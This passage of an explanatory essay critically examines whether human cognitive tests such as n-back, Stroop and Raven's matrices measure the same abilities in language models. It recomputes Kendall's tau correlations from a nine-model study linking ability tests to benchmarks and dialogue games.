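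GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 27B named the right letter a little over half the time. Gemma began with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier replies with ones that fitted the 1-back task. The more replies they replaced, the more likely Gemma was to continue with 1-back. Seeing its earlier replies can therefore hurt a model as well as help it, because it can copy its own mistakes.

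The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 99% of the time on 2-back and 93% on 3-back. Even on 10-back it named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after worked examples of every level from 1-back up. Its accuracy fell as n grew, so something other than misunderstanding the task also limits performance. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding partly explains low scores, and their evidence supports that.

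They also let models recite the last few letters before each answer, which greatly improved scores, even for the weakest models. They treat this as a different task because a person would not have time to recite the letters, but it means that changing the answer format can give a model with "poor working memory" a good score.

Good scores can also come from different processes. Language models find relevant earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight. In one run, one of the many attention components in Qwen 2 72B put an average of 72% of its weight on the correct letter. No component of Llama 3.1 70B put as much as 9% of its weight there, although that model did better on the task. Hu and Lewis say this difference puzzles them.

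The working-memory scores in the nine-model study come only from the 3-back version of this task. Momentè and colleagues measured the share of right answers, so a model that never replies "match" scores 0.667 and one that always does scores 0.333. Falcon3-10B scored 0.329, OLMo-2-13B 0.338 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.669. These scores are close to what constant answers would produce, though the models may not have been giving constant answers. Llama-3.1-8B was also one of Hu and Lewis's weakest models, naming the right letter only 17% of the time on 3-back. Yet it ranks fifth of the nine in working memory, far ahead of Falcon3-10B, and the gap between them could reflect which answer each model gives more often. Phi-4-mini scored 0.213, worse than either constant answer, which suggests a problem with the instructions or the answer format rather than memory.

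### Human-like patterns in GPT-4o

A psychological test often produces a characteristic pattern, such as the Stroop effect, as well as a score. If a model shows the same pattern as people, that might be better evidence that the test works the same way for both. In *Boundaries of executive functions in large language models*, Zhang, Qiu and Zhao compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 1,970 people on five tests of executive function, and with 39 other people on three more.

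GPT-4o resembled people on some tests. Its interference effect on the Stroop task was 89 milliseconds, against 52 for people. It could repeat longer strings of digits forwards than backwards, and its accuracy on n-back fell from 100% on 0-back to 82% on 2-back. Its results differed from people's on other tests. In the Go/No-Go task, which requires responding to some letters and not others, people often respond when they shouldn't, but GPT-4o made no mistakes. In another task, people had to keep track of the last three digits in a sequence, and did worse when each digit stayed on screen for 750 milliseconds instead of 1,750. GPT-4o did equally well at both speeds, which is unsurprising because it receives the digits as text.

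The Stroop and Go/No-Go tasks are both supposed to measure inhibition, but whether GPT-4o's inhibition looks human depends on which task is used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two tasks involve different computations, perhaps in people as well. However, some of the similarities could have a simpler explanation. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to respond as a person would, and the Stroop effect is one of the best-known findings in psychology, so the model could have learned from its training text what a person is supposed to do.

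Zhang and colleagues tried to learn more than the answers showed by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model is less certain of its words. GPT-4o was less certain on trials where it had to withhold a response, even though it always did so correctly, and they interpret this as a sign of hidden conflict. But on the n-back task, its perplexity fell as the task got harder and it made more mistakes, so perplexity doesn't track mental effort in any simple way. The study's design also poses a difficulty for the argument from correlation, because all 120 simulated participants in the main comparison were GPT-4o and together would fill only one row of a score matrix.

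Familiarity with a test can also raise scores directly. In *Artificial Neuropsychology*, Vazquez (2023) gave three GPT models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solution is easy to find online, and all three solved it in the fewest possible moves. He then disguised the puzzle as a story about moving water filters with a crane and changed the rules slightly. GPT-4's score for efficient solutions fell from 1.0 to 0.61, while five programmers averaged 0.94. GPT-4 scored 0 when told that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi. These models are old, and the changed rules may have made the puzzle harder, but the comparison shows why a famous test is a risky measure of planning in a model that may have memorised the answer.

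### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a test in a new language or culture, and they have a formal condition for when it is safe. Suppose that people's scores on a memory test follow the rule

score = 60 + 10 × ability + chance,

where 0 is average ability. Now suppose that models get 20 extra points because they can reread the items:

score = 80 + 10 × ability + chance.

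Under these rules, if a person and a model both score 80, the person's ability is 2 and the model's is 0, leaving chance aside. But a gap of 10 points between two models still represents one unit of ability, as it does between two people. If the second rule were 80 + 1 × ability + chance, one unit of ability would change a model's score by only one point, and most of the difference between models would come from something other than ability.

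The starting value (60 or 80) is called the intercept, and the multiplier is the loading. Measurement invariance holds if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where X is the test score, ξ is the ability, g is the group and F is the distribution. In other words, once we know someone's ability, knowing which group they belong to should not change our prediction of their score. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that the loadings be equal. The version with 20 extra points satisfies the weaker condition but not the full one.

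The argument from correlation compares models only with one another, so it can hold even if the test's intercept differs between models and humans. It doesn't strictly need equal loadings either. But the test must load substantially on the named ability in models, and other properties must not affect the score much. NeuroCognition uses ten models and one test per ability, which isn't enough to estimate the loadings. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the tests carry over to models rather than showing it.

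Where researchers have checked, the results have been discouraging. Sühr and colleagues found in earlier work that models' answers to personality questionnaires don't vary together in the way people's do. They also cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues, in which models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality didn't predict their behavior on related tasks. These questionnaires measure traits and attitudes, so the findings don't settle whether invariance holds for ability tests, but they are a reason not to assume it.

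It can also fail between models, which matters more for correlations. Sühr and colleagues count 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions in MMLU. If training on legal texts raises a model's accuracy on law by ten percentage points, the model gets about 176 more questions right. The same improvement in chemistry would add only about 30. Two models with the same general ability can thus get different scores because their developers trained them on different material.

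Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *M3GIA*, go furthest in applying the structure of human cognitive abilities to models. They wrote or collected 1,800 multiple-choice questions in six languages, covering five of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and tested 24 models that process both pictures and text. They left out memory and processing speed because in a model these depend heavily on outside technology such as databases. They then fitted a factor model to the answers of 480 people and used it to calculate an overall intelligence score for each AI model.

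A factor model fitted to people's test scores gives each ability a weight based on how those scores vary together. Those weights may be wrong for AI models, whose abilities are very uneven. Song and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored 79.6% on reading and writing, slightly above the human average of 78.1%, but only 46.3% on visual processing, where people averaged 81.1%. If reading and writing counted three times as much as visual processing, and nothing else counted, GPT-4o would be about 8 points behind people. If visual processing counted three times as much, it would be about 26 points behind. The overall score therefore depends on weights taken from human data, and calculating it doesn't test whether the factor structure found in people also fits AI models.

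### Whether AI needs its own tests

Sühr and colleagues think that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI systems. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Test makers choose questions and scoring to suit a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, that doesn't include language models. The trait being tested may not apply to models either, since psychologists arrived at it by studying creatures with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues would rather define new traits from the ways models actually differ. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) similarly lists the use of benchmarks meant for people among five human-centred assumptions that may be holding research back.

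Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a lot of work. Calibrating a test requires a representative sample of test-takers, and it is unclear what that would be for language models. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. It is also unclear whether a model should count as one individual or as a population, since it can adopt many personas. New models appear so quickly that any calibration could soon be out of date.

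Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, agree that human tests can't simply be transferred to models, but they would start with those tests and revise them. In their view, a human ability such as working memory gives researchers something to look for, but a model need not have it in the human form. They warn against two mistakes that lead people to underestimate models.

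A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because it may have failed for an unrelated reason. In one study, researchers found that people did better than models at matching subjects and verbs in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and training. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

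It is often hard to tell which of a test's demands are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could solve puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which language models did badly without tools. Whether the shuffled puzzles are a fairer test of analogy or test something else depends on whether counting is part of that ability, which we can't determine from the scores.

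The second mistake is to dismiss a model's ability because it works differently from ours. A model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method, whereas a model that has only memorised a table of sums can't. Millière and Rathkopf therefore judge a method by how well it carries over to new cases. This is a good reply to people who insist on human-like mechanisms, but it doesn't help to interpret a test score, because we can't tell from a high score alone whether the method is general.

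The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want evidence that a test measures the intended ability in models, and both recommend experiments that are impossible with people, such as changing a model's training data or examining its internal workings. They disagree mainly about where to begin, and Millière and Rathkopf have the more practical plan. Hu and Lewis started from a human test, changed the answer format, and learned why some models were failing. Designing a model-specific test of the same thing would have first required some idea of what to look for.

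But revising a human test makes it harder to use the test to explain benchmarks in terms of human abilities. After enough changes, a test of "working memory" may be an excellent test of how well models track information in a long text. A correlation with it would then support a claim about that ability, and the human name would add nothing. Momentè and colleagues cite Millière and Rathkopf in support of starting from human tests, and call their own collection a first step. Its tests have yet to be revised and are still named after human abilities.

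### Answer formats and guessing

Even with a good test, details of the set-up can change which model scores highest. The third test in NeuroCognition is a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rules of a 3 × 3 grid and fills in the missing cell. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same items with eight answer options and again with a blank to fill in. With options, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.69, Claude Sonnet 4 0.56 and GPT-5 0.54. Without them, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Grok 0.56 and Claude 0.39. People averaged 0.43 with options and 0.44 without. A study that used only one format would rank the models' abstract reasoning differently depending on which format it chose.

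A model's score can also vary when the test is repeated unchanged. In three identical runs of the easy picture version of SWM, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would be weak evidence of how it compares with other models.

The nine-model study contains several such choices. On the planning test, the models at first scored close to zero, partly because the scoring program accepts only a strict answer format. After Momentè and colleagues showed them five worked examples, scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.34. On the causal-reasoning test, the program looks for "yes" or "no" at the start of the reply, so a model that explains its reasoning first may get no credit. On the cognitive flexibility test, replies that the program couldn't read didn't count at all. Differences in how well models follow formats can therefore affect one ability score and not another.

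Each of the 1,267 items in WinoGrande, the test of common-sense reasoning, is a sentence with a gap and two options. In one, somebody making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to get larger jars because the ____ were too big, and the right answer is "glow sticks". The program takes the option to which the model assigns the higher probability as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything or follow an answer format. Millière and Rathkopf use the glow-stick item to show that a wrong answer need not mean a lack of common sense. An experimental model that can vary its number of internal steps answered "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks" after more.

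Guessing would score 0.50 on average, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,267) = 0.014.

A WinoGrande score has to be about two standard errors above 50%, or roughly 52.8%, before we can be reasonably confident that it isn't the result of guessing. The nine models scored between 51% and 60%. Falcon3-10B, Phi-4-mini and both OLMo-2 models scored 52% or less, so their results are indistinguishable from guessing. In another collection of 591 models, the average score was 74%. In the nine-model study, Llama-3.3-70B scored only 58% on WinoGrande but 78% on MMLU. The model probably doesn't lack common sense. Something about the set-up is a more likely explanation for its low WinoGrande score, though it is unclear what.

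The causal-reasoning test has the same problem. It has 10,112 yes-or-no questions, so the standard error is only 0.005, but both OLMo-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B still scored between 0.499 and 0.504. If "yes" and "no" are equally common among the correct answers, those three models did no better than chance.

A rank correlation uses the order of the models' scores even when those scores are no better than guessing. On WinoGrande, four of the nine models may have been guessing. Two of them, the OLMo-2 models, tied exactly, and luck could easily have decided the order of the other five pairs among the four. Those six pairs are a sixth of the 36 that nine models form.

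## Computing the correlation in a study of nine models

Momentè and colleagues published their scores, so readers can recompute all the correlations between ability tests and benchmarks, even without knowing what the ability tests measure in a model. Most of the correlations are positive, but nine models are too few to show that an ability is more closely related to one kind of benchmark than to another, which is the comparison that interests the researchers most.

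### The models, benchmarks and games

The nine models have between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters and come from five families: OLMo-2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and Phi-4. The researchers chose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that others could reproduce the results. All nine scored above 70% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, since a model must be able to follow instructions to play a game or take a test.

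Momentè and colleagues didn't use chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This kept the conditions the same for every model. They acknowledge that reasoning could improve some scores more than others, so the correlations might be different for the many newer models that reason at length before answering.

They chose two standard benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mixture of difficult problems in areas such as linguistics, child development, mathematics and common sense. In both, the model answers one question at a time and the program compares its answer with the correct one. The researchers wanted to contrast this with using language for a purpose over several turns, so they also had the models play games from clembench, a collection of dialogue games. A program called the Game Master passes messages between the players. The correlations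 cover five games:

- **Taboo.** One player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, and the other has to guess it.
- **Reference Game.** Both players see the same three grids, possibly in different orders. One describes a particular grid and the other has to pick it out.
- **Private/Shared.** A customer answers a travel agent's questions, for example that they want to go to Dresden by overnight bus. After each answer, a third party asks the customer what the agent already knows.
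- **Wordle (Clue).** The player has to guess a five-letter word, starting from a clue. After each guess the program marks which letters are in the word and which are also in the right place.
- **Wordle (Critic).** This is the same game, except that another player comments on the guesser's suggestions.

The researchers left ordinary Wordle and the Image Game out of the correlations because most models scored 0 on them, seven of the nine on Wordle and six on the Image Game. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the few to win at ordinary Wordle. In one game it opened with "house", and after later feedback showed that h, i, n and e were all in the right places, it won with "whine".

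Before turning to abilities, Momentè and colleagues concluded that games tell models apart better than benchmarks do. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are almost the same size, scored 78% and 83% on the MMLU benchmark but 90% and 48% on the game Private/Shared. The researchers infer that making models bigger isn't enough to make them good at using language in conversation.

That comparison doesn't hold for every game. On Taboo, the same two models scored 69% and 71%. Games are also worse than benchmarks at separating the weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-10B and Phi-4-mini all scored exactly 0 on Private/Shared, whereas no two models tied on MMLU. So whether games or benchmarks separate models better depends on how good the models are.

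### What the study found

The researchers tested the models on 11 abilities and measured how closely each test's ranking of the models matched the rankings from the benchmarks and games. They report that causal and logical reasoning correlate with both. Planning is more closely related to the benchmarks, and working memory to the games. Among the socio-emotional skills, pragmatics appears relevant to both, and theory of mind correlates better with the games. They call this last analysis speculative because nobody has yet carefully designed tests of socio-emotional skills for language models.

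The table gives Kendall's tau for every combination, recomputed from the published scores of all nine models. Tau is 1 when two tests rank the models identically and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Tested individually, values of about 0.53 or more are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ability test | MMLU | BBH | Taboo | Reference Game | Private/Shared | Wordle (Clue) | Wordle (Critic) |
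|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Planning | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Working memory | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
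| Pragmatics | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Social common sense | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.37 | −0.03 | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Attribution and judgement | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 | −0.09 |

These values fit the reported pattern. Planning correlates more strongly with MMLU (tau = 0.78) and BBH (0.67) than with any game, although the Reference Game comes close at 0.65. Theory of mind has its two highest correlations with games. The games also differ a good deal from one another. Working memory, for example, isn't equally related to all of them, and it correlates with Wordle (Clue) exactly as strongly as with the two benchmarks.

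Momentè and colleagues write in the abstract of their proceedings paper that core executive functions and socio-emotional skills correlate more with games than with benchmarks. The table only partly supports this. Of the three core executive functions, inhibitory control had no test and cognitive flexibility correlates weakly with nearly everything, so the claim about core functions rests on working memory alone. Of the five socio-emotional tests, only theory of mind and emotional intelligence clearly correlate more with the games. Pragmatics, if anything, correlates more with the benchmarks, and the correlations for attribution are all close to zero.

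Social common sense correlates negatively with all seven. The dataset may measure something other than social common sense in these models, or the negative values may be due to chance. It is less likely that models with a better grasp of social norms tend to be worse at Taboo, academic questions and everything else. Across nine models, tau between two unrelated tests has a standard deviation of 0.27, so a value of −0.28 is not unusual.

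### Kendall's tau by hand

The correlations of working memory with Taboo and MMLU are calculated from the models' ranks on each test. The next table lists the models from best to worst on the working-memory test and shows their Taboo and MMLU results, with scores in per cent and ranks in brackets.

| Model | Working memory | Taboo | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 (1) | 69.4 (3) | 77.6 (2) |
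| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 (2) | 70.6 (1) | 82.6 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8 (3) | 70.3 (2) | 74.1 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 (4) | 30.6 (6) | 66.5 (5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 (5) | 46.9 (4) | 63.1 (8) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 63.8 (6) | 16.1 (9) | 59.7 (9) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 33.8 (7) | 31.7 (5) | 63.3 (7) |
| Falcon3-10B | 32.9 (8) | 28.1 (7) | 72.0 (4) |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.3 (9) | 27.5 (8) | 66.3 (6) |

Nine models form 36 pairs, and two tests disagree about a pair if they put it in opposite orders. To find the disagreements, go down the Taboo column and count, for each model, how many models below it have a better Taboo rank. Llama-3.3-70B has two (ranks 1 and 2), Qwen2.5-7B has two (4 and 5), and OLMo-2-7B has three (5, 7 and 8). No other model has any, so working memory and Taboo disagree on 7 pairs and agree on the other 29:

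tau = (29 − 7) / 36 = 0.61.

The same count for MMLU gives 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 disagreements:

tau = (26 − 10) / 36 = 0.44.

Some games need a correction for ties. Three models scored 0 on Private/Shared, and the three pairs they form are neither agreements nor disagreements. Momentè and colleagues used a version called tau-b, which is

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂)),

where P is the number of agreements, Q is the number of disagreements, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on only the first or only the second test. Working memory and Private/Shared agree on 28 pairs, disagree on 5 and have 3 ties on the second test, so tau-b is 23/√(33 × 36), or 0.67.

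Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so with so few models, small changes in score can have a noticeable effect. The top three models on Taboo are within 1.2 percentage points, yet their order accounts for two of the seven disagreements with working memory. If Llama-3.3-70B had scored 71% instead of 69.4%, tau would have been 0.72. On MMLU, OLMo-2-13B is ahead of Llama-3.1-8B by less than 0.3 points, and reversing those two would reduce the ten disagreements to nine.

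Momentè and colleagues preferred tau to the Pearson correlation because they thought it more robust with few data points. They also tried Pearson and found mostly similar patterns, but with stronger positive and negative correlations. Ranking limits the influence of a single extreme score but can't make up for having only nine models.

### Statistical significance with nine models

A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. Suppose that a model's working-memory score has nothing to do with its Taboo score. Then, with the working-memory order fixed, all 362,880 possible orders of the nine models on Taboo are equally likely. In 4,489 of them, there are seven or fewer disagreements. In another 4,489 there are at least 29, which is an equally strong correlation in the opposite direction. The probability is therefore

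p = 2 × 4,489 / 362,880 = 0.025.

The next table gives the results for other numbers of disagreements, assuming no ties.

| Disagreements, out of 36 | Tau | p |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.119 |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05, which here requires eight disagreements or fewer. Working memory is therefore significantly correlated with Taboo but not with MMLU or BBH, which each have ten disagreements.

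A tau of 0.44 is a positive correlation, and working memory and MMLU rank 26 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. With thirteen models, the same tau would have been significant. The correlations that are significant may overstate the true ones. With nine models, tau must be about 0.56 or more to be significant, so a smaller true correlation reaches significance only when chance has exaggerated it.

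Even if the correlation between working memory and Taboo is real, it could have other explanations. IFEval, the instruction-following test that the researchers used to select models, also orders exactly seven pairs of models differently from Taboo. This isn't surprising, because game scores depend partly on the share of games a model managed to play, and a model that ignores the instructions will complete fewer. The working-memory test may also resemble the games because both take place over many turns, but the cognitive flexibility test has many turns too and hardly correlates with the games.

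### Comparing two correlations

To show that working memory matters more for Taboo than for MMLU, a researcher has to test the difference between the two correlations. It isn't enough that only the Taboo correlation is significant. If one benchmark had eight disagreements with working memory and another had nine, the first correlation would be significant (p = 0.045) and the second wouldn't (p = 0.075), although they differ by a single pair of models.

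MMLU and Taboo rank most pairs of models the same way, so only the nine pairs they rank differently can help show which of them is more closely related to working memory. The working-memory test agrees with Taboo on six of these pairs and with MMLU on three, a difference of three pairs. A completely random ranking of the models would split the nine pairs at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time, so there is practically no evidence that working memory is more closely related to Taboo than to MMLU.

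The evidence for the other two contrasts is somewhat better. Of the same nine pairs, the theory-of-mind test orders eight as Taboo does and one as MMLU does. The planning test orders eight as MMLU does and one as Taboo does. A random ranking would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. Neither result is statistically significant, but both would be worth checking with more models.

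Seven of the nine pairs involve Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-13B. These models rank fourth and fifth on Taboo but eighth and seventh on MMLU. They rank second and fourth on the theory-of-mind test, but last and second to last on the planning test. Both contrasts therefore depend heavily on how these two models happened to score. Five models scored below 10% on the planning test, which has a strict answer format, so their order may not reflect how well they plan.

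The choice of game matters too. The theory-of-mind ranking differs from the MMLU ranking on 13 pairs and from the Reference Game ranking on 12, so the advantage theory of mind has with Taboo almost disappears. Private/Shared is the game that most obviously requires theory of mind, because the customer must track what the agent knows. But its correlation with the theory-of-mind test is only 0.44, lower than with working memory (0.67) or emotional intelligence (0.78). If the test and the game both measured theory of mind well, their correlation would probably be higher than the other two. The zeros on Private/Shared make this comparison less informative, but it does not support the idea that games correlate with the test because they require theory of mind.

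The working-memory result also depends on two models with doubtful scores. Working memory and Taboo rank six pairs of models in the opposite order to MMLU, and five of those pairs include Falcon3-10B or Phi-4-mini. Neither model did better on the working-memory test than it would have by always giving the same answer, so their scores may have little to do with memory. Without these two models, working memory ranks 3 of the remaining 21 pairs differently from MMLU and 5 differently from Taboo. Its correlation becomes 0.71 with MMLU (p = 0.030) and 0.52 with Taboo (p = 0.14), which reverses the original result. Dropping models after seeing their scores can't establish a new finding, but the original result is weak evidence because it depends on these two scores.

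### Testing 77 correlations

With 11 abilities and seven benchmarks and games, there are 77 correlations. Even if none of the ability tests had anything to do with the benchmarks or games, about 5% of the correlations would still be significant by chance:

77 × 0.05 = 3.85.

So about four significant results would be unremarkable. There are 33, or 43% of the total, and all are positive. This is good evidence that many of the scores rise together, as the third premise requires.

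The same nine models produced all the correlations, and some of the columns are nearly identical, so the result is not evidence of 33 separate relationships. MMLU and BBH rank only two pairs of models differently, so an ability test that matches one by chance will almost certainly match the other. Chance results would therefore tend to occur in clusters. Unrelated tests would produce four false positives on average, but a particular set could easily produce none or a dozen.

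A common way to guard against false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes

0.05 / 77 = 0.00065.

To pass the significance threshold, an ability test and a benchmark or game would have to rank no more than two of the 36 pairs of models differently. None does. Logical reasoning with MMLU and causal reasoning with BBH come closest, with three disagreements each and a p of 0.00085. The correlation between working memory and Taboo is much further from the threshold, with a p of 0.025.

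The Bonferroni correction is strict, especially when the tests overlap as much as these do, so failing it doesn't mean all 33 correlations are false. The case is fairly strong for logical and causal reasoning, since both correlate significantly with both benchmarks and at least three games. The correction matters more for the results the researchers use to distinguish games from benchmarks. Theory of mind, for example, correlates significantly with only two of the seven. A researcher who expected one particular correlation in advance could reasonably test it at the usual 5% level, but Momentè and colleagues examined the whole table and then described the pattern they saw.

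### The version with eight models

Another version of the paper computes the correlations from only eight models. Removing Phi-4-mini from the nine-model scores reproduces that version's figures, so comparing the two versions shows how much one model can change the correlations. Eight models form 28 pairs, and without ties a correlation is significant only if the two rankings disagree on five pairs or fewer.

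| Correlation | Eight models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory and MMLU | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Working memory and BBH | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Working memory and Taboo | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Emotional intelligence and MMLU | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Emotional intelligence and Taboo | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Emotional intelligence and Private/Shared | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Planning and MMLU | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Planning and Taboo | 0.36 | 0.39 |
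| Theory of mind and MMLU | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Theory of mind and Taboo | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The eight-model version singles out emotional intelligence and theory of mind as more closely related to games than to benchmarks. The correlation between emotional intelligence and the game Private/Shared is 0.98, the highest in either version. The two scores rank no pair of models in opposite orders, and tau is below 1 only because two models tied at 0 on the game. The ninth model, Phi-4-mini, has the fourth-best score for emotional intelligence but also scored 0 on Private/Shared. Adding it creates three pairs that the two scores rank in opposite orders, which lowers the correlation to 0.78. That correlation is still significant, but emotional intelligence's average correlation with the five games now exceeds its average correlation with the two benchmarks by 0.14, down from 0.28. The nine-model version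 no longer singles out emotional intelligence.

Phi-4-mini has the opposite effect on working memory. Among the other eight models, the working-memory ranking disagrees with the BBH and Taboo rankings on six pairs each, so the two correlations are equal. Phi-4-mini is last in working memory, eighth on Taboo and fifth on BBH, so it adds one disagreement with Taboo and four with BBH. The difference between the two correlations therefore comes entirely from Phi-4-mini, which has a dubious score.

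Planning and theory of mind look much the same in both versions, so those contrasts don't depend on Phi-4-mini. They still depend on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-13B, which are in both versions. Because the two versions share eight of their nine models, their agreement is a much weaker check than repeating the study with different models would be.

### Studies of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full study, with ability tests, benchmarks and dialogue games, on models released in 2026. Several studies have repeated parts of it.

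*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares overall clembench scores in English with four other rankings of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Tau is 0.60 with LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond, 0.20 with HLE, and 0.00 with BrowseComp, which tests models as agents. The researchers say they would expect this decline if dialogue games measure something that existing benchmarks miss.

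Five models form only ten pairs, so the four values correspond to two, three, four and five disagreements, and each step in the apparent decline comes from one more pair. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have a tau of 0.60 or more, positive or negative, 23% of the time, and only perfect agreement would be statistically significant. The researchers say their figures describe only these five models. They also note that much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which is third of the five on the games but 91st on LMArena. Their explanation is that the model plays reliably but people don't much like talking to it. The comparison in *Language Equality has a Price* includes no ability tests, so it can't show whether working memory or theory of mind is related to performance on the games.

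*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes closest to repeating the ability comparison. Across ten models, the average score on the three NeuroCognition tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the average score on 11 benchmarks (p = 0.001). This is strong evidence of an overall relationship and agrees with the mostly positive correlations in the nine-model study.

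The researchers also paired individual tests with benchmarks that they thought required the same ability. A picture version of the abstract-reasoning test had a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, but only 0.09 with the average of the 11 benchmarks. A selective relationship like this could show which ability a benchmark draws on. But the ARC-AGI 2 result comes from only six models (p = 0.024), and the researchers describe the test as the strongest predictor of that benchmark, which suggests that they had several tests to choose from. As in the nine-model study, the highest of several correlations is likely to be an overestimate.

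Haznitrama and colleagues' test of cognitive flexibility, the hard text version of the card-sorting task, correlated only 0.24 with a benchmark of switching between tasks (p = 0.50). With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.76, so the true correlation could be strong, absent or negative. The researchers explain that the benchmark makes models switch tasks only once per item, whereas card sorting makes them repeatedly work out a new rule. That may be right, but if they treat a high correlation as support for a shared ability and attribute a low one only to a difference in the intensity of the demands, no result could count against a shared ability. Their explanation would be more convincing if they had predicted in advance which correlations should be low.

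Unlike the other studies here, *lmgame-Bench* (2025) uses benchmarks to interpret games. The researchers correlated models' ranks on several video games with their ranks on standard benchmarks. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding benchmarks, and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama, correlated strongly with a language benchmark. The researchers left out Super Mario Bros. because its scores varied too much from run to run. The published version covers 13 models, which is more than the other studies but still few for comparing one correlation with another. Interpreting games this way also requires knowing what the benchmarks measure. A correlation between Sokoban and mathematics could mean that both require planning, or equally that developers who train their models heavily on mathematics also produce models that are good at puzzles.

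A better design includes the comparison with general language ability in the hypothesis. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) examines whether language models use the same internal resources for theory of mind and pragmatics. The researchers first predict that the two scores are positively correlated across models. They note that this could happen simply because models that understand language better do better on both. They therefore also hypothesize that, with suitable controls, a model's theory-of-mind score predicts its pragmatics score better than its general language ability does. They measure language ability with two separate benchmarks. If the first prediction held but the second failed, general language ability would remain the simpler explanation for the correlation.

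## Why almost all benchmark scores rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the subjects are different. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models on 12 tests, from algebra to European history. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold. People's test scores show it too, but the correlations are weaker, averaging about 0.45 to 0.50.

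Because almost all benchmark scores rise together, the fourth premise, that the link between an ability test and a benchmark is specific, is hard to establish. To check it, researchers need to know how much of a correlation comes from whatever all the tests have in common, which they usually estimate with principal component analysis or factor analysis.

### Components and factors

The correlations below come from Ilić and Gignac's data. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, and the history test consists of questions about passages on US history.

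| | HellaSwag | GSM8K | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
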